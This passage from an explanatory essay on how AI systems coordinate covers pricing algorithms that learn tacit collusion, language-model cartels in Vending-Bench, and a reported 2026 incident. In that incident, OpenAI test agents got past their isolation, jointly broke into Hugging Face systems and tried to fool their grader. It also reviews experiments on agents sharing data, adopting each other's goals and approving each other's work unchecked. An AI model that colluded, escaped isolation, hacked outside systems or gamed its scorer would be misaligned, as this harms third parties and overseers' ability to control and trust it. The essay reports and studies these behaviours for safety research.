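new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

The learning rate, α, sets how far the entry moves towards the latest evidence. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and an entry is 6.00. If the program earns 0.30 and the highest entry in the next row is 6.20, the evidence in the square brackets is 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, so the entry rises to about 6.03.

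The rival's price helps determine which row the program uses next. If the rival tends to answer price cuts with low prices of its own, cutting the price leads to rows with lower entries, so the entry for cutting the price gradually falls. A program can learn this way to keep its price high, although nothing in its table represents a rival, a threat or an agreement.

The program also has to try prices that look bad to learn whether they are. It does this by choosing a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β sets how quickly the experimenting declines. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, a program chose at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent of the time after a million.

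### What the programs learned

For each combination of settings, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each with a new pair of programs. A session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took from about 400,000 to several million periods.

Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, from which neither seller would gain by moving alone if they met only once, was about 1.47. One owner of both products would have charged about 1.92, the monopoly price. To measure where the programs ended up between these two, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

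profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

For every 100 potential customers, each seller earns about 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. A seller that earns 32 has therefore made about 85 per cent of the possible gain.

Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, and the average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. Schildknecht rewrote the original code in another programming language and got the same range (*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, 2026). Calvano and colleagues also varied the market in many ways.

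| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two sellers with 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row is close to ordinary competition. The exact competitive price was not on the list of 15, and rounding it up to the next available price would alone produce a gain of 12 per cent. Programs with no memory of past prices also came close to competing. The punishment calculation predicts both results, since a seller that can't remember a price cut can't punish it, and a seller that ignores the future isn't deterred by later punishment.

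People seem to find it harder than programs do to keep prices high without communicating. In early laboratory experiments, two human sellers often managed it, three rarely did, and four or more almost never did, though some later experiments found more coordination in larger groups. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people and Q-learning programs in the same market. Pairs of programs kept prices higher than pairs of people did. When a program that had finished learning faced a person, prices were about the same as between two people. In markets with three sellers, a single program made competition stronger, and prices could exceed the human level only when more than one seller was a program.

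Werner's market was small enough to see what the programs had learned. Sixty customers each buy one item from the cheapest seller and will pay up to 4. Two sellers that both charge 4 split the customers and earn 120 each, but if one drops its price to 3, it gets every customer and earns 180. The most successful programs learned a strategy called win-stay lose-shift. In its simplest form, a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise.

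Suppose two such sellers both charge 4, and somebody makes one of them drop to 3 for a round. Their prices now differ, so in the next round both charge 1 and each earn 30. Their prices then match again, and both go back to 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the seller that cut its price earns 180 + 0.95 × 30, or 208.5, over the first two rounds. It would have earned 120 + 0.95 × 120, or 234, by staying at 4. The strategy fits in one line of code and needs no memory beyond the previous round.

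### After a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which high prices alone would not show. They let each pair finish learning, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both continue with the strategies they had learned.

The other program typically cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, its price fell to about 1.54 on average. The two then gradually raised their prices and were usually back at their original prices after five to seven periods. The program forced to cut first lost 3 to 4 per cent of its total discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

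After one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both programs set even lower prices in the next period. This looks like a price war in which each program has learned to cut its price because the other will, since programs that were simply drifting back to their usual prices would not cut further.

Economists often model collusion with a harsher threat, in which one price cut ends cooperation for good. None of the programs learned this strategy. If they had, one of them would sooner or later have cut its price by accident while still experimenting, and started a long price war. In 92 per cent of sessions, the strategies they did learn led back to the usual prices from every possible starting point.

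Different pairs of programs settled on different pricing patterns. Only 28 per cent of sessions ended with both programs charging the same constant price. In the others, the two charged different prices, or their prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually of two periods. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the average profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. Like the Hanabi programs, each seller had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. But the sellers could still learn, and most of the gain returned in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

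### Whether firms should expect this

The strongest criticism is in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026), which argues that Q-learning programs learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals. At one setting in the middle of Calvano and colleagues' range, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if a program could change its price every five minutes. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 per period also values a profit 100 periods away at less than 1 per cent of the same profit today, so the high profits at the end of training are worth practically nothing to it at the beginning.

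Den Boer and colleagues also object that the competing firms in these simulations all use the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and list of prices. The firms are also committed to keeping the algorithm, even though the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues considered outperforms it. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to synchronise their software this closely, and then the firms would be colluding rather than the programs. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that competition authorities have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing programs, unless firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or write them with collusion in mind.

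Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. Their programs began to raise prices long before they finished learning, and a firm could do much of the training in simulation before using the program in a real market. The experiment with new partners provides some support for this, but it also shows that little of a program's training carries over at first, and it did not test a rival with a completely different kind of software. The original experiment is therefore a weak forecast of how such programs would behave in real businesses. It still shows that two simple programs, each a table of numbers updated by a one-line rule, can learn to coordinate without messages if they have enough time together.

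### High prices from bad learning

Programs can also keep prices high because they have failed to learn that cutting them would be more profitable. In a 2008 study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, cited by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning sellers produced less than competing firms should, which pushed prices up. They produced even less when they had no memory and ignored future profits, so the threat of punishment cannot have been the reason.

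*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found both kinds of result in one simulated financial market. Several Q-learning traders know what an asset is worth, and the other participants don't. If the asset is underpriced, each informed trader wants to buy, but large orders push the price up and leave less profit for all of them. Trading cautiously is like charging a high price in a shop, because the informed traders all earn more if none of them trades too aggressively.

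When there was little random trading by others and prices were slow to reflect information, the programs learned to punish by all trading aggressively for a while if the price moved much further than usual, which reduced everyone's profits. When there was a lot of random trading, or prices reflected information well, the programs did not learn to punish, and Dou and colleagues proved that even perfectly rational traders could not have made such a threat work. The programs still traded cautiously and earned more than traders should earn when they compete.

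As a simplified example, suppose cautious trading always earns 5, while aggressive trading earns 16 half the time and loses 4 the other half, for an average of 6. A program has estimated this average correctly and has a learning rate of 0.15, so it moves its estimate 15% of the way toward each new result. Ignoring later profits, one bad result lowers the estimate to 4.5. That is less than cautious trading earns, so the program stops trading aggressively and rarely gets the chance to correct its mistake. One good result would have raised the estimate to 7.5, but the program would then have kept trading aggressively until bad luck eventually pulled the estimate below 5. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the programs end up avoiding the riskier strategy.

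Dou and colleagues call the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". The routes respond differently to changes in the market, so an experimenter can tell them apart.

| | Threat of punishment | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Less random trading | More collusive profit | Less collusive profit |
| More weight on future profits | More collusive profit | Little effect |
| Main source of the extra profit | Investors who don't respond to information | People who trade at random |

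Only the programs that rely on punishment are coordinating. Traders that are all too cautious because of the same bias act alike without coordinating, like people who run to the same shelter when it rains. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can work well even when traders are naive, but that this assumes the traders make different mistakes. Programs that run the same model or learn from similar data may make the same mistakes.

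By these standards, Calvano and colleagues' sellers are mostly of the punishing kind. They stopped colluding when they had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. In about half of the sessions in the main experiment, neither seller could have earned more against the other's strategy. In the remaining sessions, their profits were usually within a fraction of a per cent of the best possible.

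Dou and colleagues also suggest why traders might keep a simple program even if a better one exists. If one trader upgraded, the others would have to follow, and nobody would end up making much profit. This could answer den Boer and colleagues' point about better pricing rules, but it is not very convincing on its own, because each trader would still be tempted to upgrade first, just as each seller is tempted to undercut.

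### German petrol stations

The German petrol market is a good place to look for such effects because stations have to disclose their prices, which lets pricing programs follow rivals closely. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the price and the cost of the fuel.

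Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer which ones did. Clark and Ershov, two of the team, describe the method in their 2023 article of the same name. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to the oil price and the local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017.

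Stations that adopt new software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. Stations without local competitors saw no increase, which suggests that the software did more than predict demand better.

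In places with only two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and the increase was almost 40 per cent compared with places where none did. Stations in these markets became no more likely to follow a rival's price rise, but they did become more likely to match a price cut immediately, so a rival that expected this would have little reason to cut its price.

We would expect this if pricing programs had learned to punish price cuts, but it does not prove that they did. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the petrol brands or the software companies. The software is secret, and its designers may have programmed it to match price cuts. Rival stations may also have bought it from the same supplier, in which case the supplier could have been coordinating them, deliberately or not.

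### Separate aims that fit together

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study pass the rough test for coordination, because when one seller was forced to change its price, the other changed its price too. The price each pair settled on also resembles a convention, since other pairs settled on different prices.

Unlike the copies of OpenAI Five, the sellers do not share an aim. Each program's table records only its own profit, and if one program stopped punishing price cuts, the other would learn to take its customers.

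Two sellers with unequal costs would maximise their combined profit if the one with lower costs sold more and the other sold less. In experiments with such sellers, the pricing programs instead settled on prices that favoured the seller with higher costs, so their combined profit was lower than it could have been. Neither program could pay the other to sell less, and neither gained from the other's profit.

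High prices don't require both sellers to avoid competing. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, discusses a case in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed pattern and the other learns the best reply to that pattern. Both earn well, but Hartline argues that this is not collusion, because the second seller is competing normally.

The programs in Calvano and colleagues' market are far simpler than AlphaZero, and it would be harder to argue that they want anything. Two copies of AlphaZero never cooperate, but these programs can, because both can profit from the same outcome and each has a record of the other's last price. Their cooperation is also limited, because a program that can only read two prices and set one cannot recruit a third seller or hide what it is doing from a regulator.

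### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid several of the limits of Q-learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a program. The two copies could not exchange messages.

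Both sellers soon charged more than the competitive price, by an amount that depended on a few lines in their instructions. When the instructions repeated that profit was the priority, the sellers earned close to the monopoly profit. Another version, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. A separate test showed that sellers with either version already had the information that undercutting increases sales, so the extra sentence did not lower prices by adding new information.

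The models' notes suggested a concern with avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the finished runs, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The seller then charged about 4 cents more on average, for a product that cost a dollar to make. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount, so erasing the notes cannot explain both results. Sellers also tended to raise or lower their prices after the competitor did, but this response was weak, and it is less direct evidence of punishment than Calvano and colleagues got by forcing price cuts.

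Den Boer and colleagues' objection about time mostly doesn't apply to these sellers, because they need only a few hundred periods. The objection about matching software applies in part. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different instructions, both still charged high prices, but the seller whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more. A firm that noticed this would have reason to switch to those instructions, which would lower prices somewhat.

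Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Its average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. GPT-5.2 coordinated much faster than the Q-learning programs, which needed long training, but its average profit works out to a profit gain of about 43 per cent, half of what they reached.

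Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, has each model run a simulated vending machine business for a year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In one version, several models have machines at the same location and can write to one another. Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there with rivals that included GPT-5.2. According to Futurism, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Claude wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Claude also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, so it was hardly treating their success as a shared aim.

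A seller that can send messages can propose a price directly, whereas Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of periods to find one. It can also choose its partners and tell one rival what another has agreed to. The messages leave written evidence of an agreement, which competition authorities usually look for and Q-learning programs never produce.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier versions. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Sellers can agree on a price by email, but one that expects to earn 15 by undercutting and 10 by keeping its word has a reason to keep it only if it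 expects undercutting to start a price war.

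## General-purpose agents that worked together in July 2026

The sellers in Vending-Bench could write to one another because Andon Labs gave them email. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated, but more than a thousand of them found a way to communicate. Although nobody at OpenAI had told them to, they jointly broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models and datasets), and tried to mislead the program that would score their work.

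OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board in the main period, over 90 per cent took part.

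### How separate tasks became one project

The agents were language models with access to a computer. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

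In many tasks, the specified flaw did not allow a break-in, so no agent could succeed in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them.

One of the stuck agents noticed that others were using the same store of software packages. It reasoned that they might have the same or a related task, and left a request for help where they could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

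The agents soon worked out the hidden codes without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. They spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they had.

This mistake gave them all the same problem. Their tasks differed, but they expected the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one agent would work for all of them. One agent could also succeed without making another fail, unlike in chess. This project led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find data showing how the scorer worked.

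Each agent's task was still to pass its own test, just as each pricing program's task was to earn its own profit. But hundreds of agents now also shared the aim of fooling the scorer.

### Division of labour, sacrifices and failures

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. OpenAI had allowed it much more computation than the founder, so the founder sent it a file of notes and passed on the work. The newcomer then sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Other agents took over as coordinators once the attack on Hugging Face began.

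The agents also developed conventions. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan, and they called the agent responsible for a piece of shared work its "owner". In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and put the copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

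Some experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The main coordinator had recruiters look for volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, and another agent replied that the volunteer had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". At the end of its reasoning, the volunteer decided to go ahead, but Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it ran the experiment.

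Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the agent would lose 0.05 passes and the others would gain 3 in total. An agent that counts only its own result should still refuse. But if it believes its own chance is already zero, even slight concern for the others is enough reason to run the experiment. Many volunteers believed they had no chance because they thought the scorer would see that they had obtained their codes improperly.

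Not every agent accepted the risk. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it, but cancelled minutes before submitting its work because the likely benefit didn't justify the danger to its own task.

The coordination often broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no answer and went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its team's work after it posted a HOLD. A third accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures to prove who they were, although one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

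By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues still think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have, because a lone agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its own run. They could not tell how much of the remaining coordination helped and how much distracted the agents.

### Why the agents joined in

The models write out their reasoning before they act. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that most had several reasons for joining.

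| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them therefore had a reason connected with their own tasks. Common interest also explains why the board attracted agents with impossible tasks, but it explains less well why they worked so hard for one another. If any agent's discovery will help everyone, an agent that cares only about its own score should let others search, which economists call free-riding. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding, but the temptation may have been weak because an agent with an impossible task had little else to use its budget for.

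An inclination to help would explain the rest. Agents posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. In their reasoning they called one another "peers" and sometimes described their actions as altruistic. Explicit trades, in which one agent did another a favour in return for the same one, made up a very small part of the traffic.

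This inclination may have come from training. OpenAI trains its leading models to split work among several agents and exchange information through an official tool, which the ExploitGym agents did not have. In earlier training runs, the company found rare cases in which agents without the tool had left notes for one another in shared systems. Training then reinforced the habit, and the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded cooperation, as it had for the copies of OpenAI Five, but here the cooperation carried over to agents with different tasks that nobody had put on a team.

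The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

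Some agents resisted, but none of them alerted a human. A few left the board because they considered the attack unethical. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of an outside person, and the first agent obeyed.

Helpfulness is hard to separate from obedience in the riskiest cases, because recruiters had usually asked the volunteers to take part. Unrequested help, such as posting a discovery, is better evidence of an inclination to help. Common interest probably explains what the agents worked on, while their training explains why they cooperated so readily with strangers.

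### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. The model made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

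They also could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI had the right to remove confidential details from their findings. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence about that comes from OpenAI. Nearly all the transcripts came from a search for agents that had interacted with the board, so they provide little evidence about the far larger number that never did. An agent's written reasoning also may not show what caused its behaviour.

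### Experiments on unprompted cooperation

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which five copies of a model were each given eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test a few inputs per function, then had to predict the outputs for new ones, and was scored only on its own predictions. The instructions mentioned a message board but did not mention other agents or tell the model to use the board.

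With eight tests per function and the same functions for every copy, GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, GPT-6.1 Sol 28 and GPT-5.6 Terra 7, while GPT-6 Luna posted none. Google's Argon 4 posted about 29 and benefited most from the message board, with its average score rising from 0.63 without the board to 0.94 with it, where 1 is perfect. In one run, the copies of Argon asked one another to hold their tests until they had agreed on how to divide them.

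Eichhorn and colleagues also varied how many functions the agents had in common. With 16 tests per function, copies of GPT-6.1 Sol posted about the same number of messages before first reading one from another agent, whether they shared all their functions or none. Afterwards, groups that shared no functions posted 7.7 messages per run, and groups that shared all of them posted 31.8. The agents kept posting when it proved useful, which supports the common-interest explanation.

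Another version had no board, but the agents could find a shared folder containing a note in which a fictitious agent asked them to exchange data. Sol and Astra responded in every run with four or eight tests per function. Almost every copy of Luna saw the note, but none replied. When the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to communicate, so the experiment did not reproduce the first agent's unprompted message in July.

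Agents may be more likely to contact each other when they are stuck. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a small imitation of the incident with 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model. Of 50 agents that lacked a key they needed, 39 posted on a shared board even though their instructions prohibited messages to other workers.

Agents can also use one another's work without any apparent wish to communicate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) asked one agent to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another to add up those of 659838, which gives 39. Both then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither could see the other's number. In the instructions, the researchers offered each agent a storage space for its own notes and did not mention that others could use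 it.

GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated through a shared workspace without needing to know that another agent existed. They saved their own results, checked the workspace again, found the missing value and used it. Both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. When the agents had private storage instead, there were no runs in which both gave the right answer. Removing an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting cut the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry from 50 to 1.

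### Whether agents take on one another's aims

Sharing data helps an agent with its own task, but taking on another agent's aim goes further. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) came closest to testing what might cause an agent to do that. Zhang gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repairs that they could complete only by changing a protected file, which was against the rules. Some agents learned that another agent had changed the file, while others received a false message that somebody had authorised the change.

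In 104 runs where a model learned of another agent's example, no model changed the file. In 52 runs with the false permission, Sol changed it twice and Gemini once. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a message that looks like permission influences models more than another agent's example does. This result fits the case of the agent that continued after receiving "GO" better than the case of the agent whose reasoning in July included "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

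Aims can also shift gradually. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models continue from the record of a weaker agent that had strayed from its goal. Models that otherwise kept to the goal often strayed too, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. In the three-player games of *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), ordinary agents became more antisocial just by playing with others.

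Agents can come to support one another without communicating a shared aim. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work over ten rounds. The rules required them to accept work only after reading a complete log, but the log was too long to send. A correct verdict earned 10 points, and the work was correct 87 per cent of the time, so accepting unseen work earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3. The agents followed the rule at first but gradually learned to approve each other's work unchecked. Like the pricing programs, they were responding to the rewards. When Luo and colleagues trained them with rewards for evidence instead, unchecked approval by both agents fell from 65 per cent of rounds to 1 per cent.

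None of these experiments tested whether an agent would give up its own success to help a stranger. Almost all the evidence for that still comes from the July transcripts.

### What a game program lacks

The agents could use language to propose a plan that nobody had thought of before. Their shared background made this easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the July agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. This was probably because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. By contrast, Hanabi programs from separate training runs misread each other's hints, and AlphaZero would have to learn any code for communicating from scratch.

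The agents' tools let them do more than their task required, just as file access let language models tamper with a chess game. The agents needed the software package store to install programs, but they could also use it to send messages.

Many agents also ran for days, whereas AlphaZero keeps no record from one game to the next. These agents could post a question, do other work, read the answer and later help in return. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when it allowed them more reasoning.

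The first agent to post on the main board had already inferred that others might be stuck on the same problem. AlphaZero's search accounts only for an opponent, whereas a language model can consider what a stranger might know or need, and can predict a copy of itself particularly well. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), copies of a model chose destinations on a grid. When several copies wanted the same destination, each separately named which copy should have it. For five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed on the first attempt in more than 90 per cent of cases.

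*More than Independent* (2026) explains that copies of one model have the same default choices, so they can arrive at the same meeting place without arranging it, like two strangers who both go to the main station at noon. It also describes a second message board, on a public wiki, where agents made about 17,000 edits in May and June 2026, although they were supposed to be able only to read the internet, not write on it.

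## What coordination requires

Coordination seems to require five things, judging from a comparison of the pricing programs, which learned to coordinate, with copies of AlphaZero, which never do. The systems need an outcome that is better for all of them, objectives that reflect that benefit, inputs and outputs that connect them, a way to settle on one plan, and a reason to expect the others to keep to it. People who work together usually meet the first three requirements without thinking about them, but a program may fail to meet them.

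### Gains, objectives and contact

Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation problems as cases where agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. Suppose two delivery robots from different makers meet in a narrow hospital corridor. They can squeeze past each other and lose a few seconds each, or block each other and both take a five-minute detour. Passing is better for both, so they have a reason to coordinate. If both robots instead had empty batteries and the hospital had only one charger, any gain for one would be a loss for the other, as in chess.

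Each robot's objective also has to reward the gain from coordinating. A robot that minimises delivery time does better by passing the other robot, but one scored only on avoiding collisions does just as well by standing in the corridor all day. The objective doesn't have to mention the other robot or be the same as the other robot's.

Each robot then needs a sensor that detects the other and wheels that can move it aside, but it doesn't need to send messages. Systems can even coordinate without any contact while they act. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* (Ludwig, 2015) mentions saboteurs who have orders not to contact one another because contact might give them away. They can still carry out a joint plan because they all attended the same briefing. Without a briefing, a common history or some other basis for predicting one another, they would have to guess.

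### Settling on one plan

The robots can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If one keeps right with probability p and the other with probability q, they get past each other with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When q is 1/2, this equals 1/2 for any value of p. However clever a robot is, it will therefore fail half the time if its partner chooses at random. If ten robots each picked a side at random, they would all pick the same side once in 512 attempts on average.

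People can coordinate better than chance even when they can't communicate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails, so two people picked from this group would match about three times in four. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points.

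Heads stands out only to people who are used to saying "heads or tails" in that order. The prize is the same for both, so a program that receives only the payoffs cannot distinguish them. Language models, unlike the Hanabi programs, have learned such conventions from human writing.

A solution that has worked before also stands out. If the robots back up and choose again at random after each failure, they need two attempts on average, and next time they can repeat what worked. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of conventions on such precedents in *Convention* (1969). In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. The townspeople fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back.

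Having the other person ring back would have worked about as well, so the habit was a convention. Lewis also required that people prefer to follow a convention if the others do, and that all this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. No one needs to have proposed the convention.

*Shared Intentionality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, adds that conventions let strangers within a group coordinate because each one conforms. Conforming can be extremely easy for a machine, since a manufacturer can program all its robots to keep right. The manufacturer has then solved the coordination problem, and the robots only carry out the solution. They will get stuck again when they meet a robot that another manufacturer has programmed to keep left.

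### When messages can get lost

Talking has a limit as a way to settle on a plan, which computer scientists have illustrated since the 1970s with a story about two generals. Their armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either army will be destroyed if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

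The first general sends "attack at dawn". He doesn't know whether the message arrived, so he wants a reply before he risks his army. The second general replies, but doesn't know whether his reply arrived. If the first general confirms that it did, he doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived.

Two generals whose messages might get lost can't guarantee a joint attack, no matter how many confirmations they send. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee one, and consider the shortest such exchange. Its last message might get lost. The general who sent it can't tell whether it arrived, so he would attack either way, and the other general must therefore also attack either way. This makes the last message unnecessary, so a shorter exchange would work, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses later proved more broadly that agents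 can't gain common knowledge through messages that might not arrive.

The result rules out certainty, but generals who accept a small risk can usually coordinate. If each messenger has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, the first general can send three with the same order and attack regardless. He will then attack alone only once in a thousand times. The July agent that gave the others about 40 seconds to veto its plan took a much bigger risk, because it treated silence as consent.

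### A reason to rely on the others

The corridor robots don't need to trust each other, because if one keeps right, the other would only hurt itself by keeping left. Other arrangements require trust because someone could gain by breaking them. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would be happy to let them pass, but not if one of them might take the space.

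One solution is repeated play. The pricing programs kept their prices high because a price cut would have cost them more in later profits than it gained. This works best if nobody knows when the last round will be. If two sellers know they will stop competing on Friday, neither has anything to lose by undercutting the other that day. Since both will undercut on Friday, neither has a reason to keep prices high on Thursday, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

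Another solution is commitment, which means changing one's own options in advance. Suppose the parking space is worth 10 to the driver behind. If that driver first agrees to a fine of 12 for taking it, the promise to drive past becomes believable. Contracts do this with penalties. Dafoe and colleagues also list reputation, delegation and hardware as ways to commit.

Programs can also coordinate in a way that people cannot, by reading each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by submitting a different program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

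Suppose two sellers will compete for only one day, with these profits.

| | Other seller: high price | Other seller: low price |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| Low price | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

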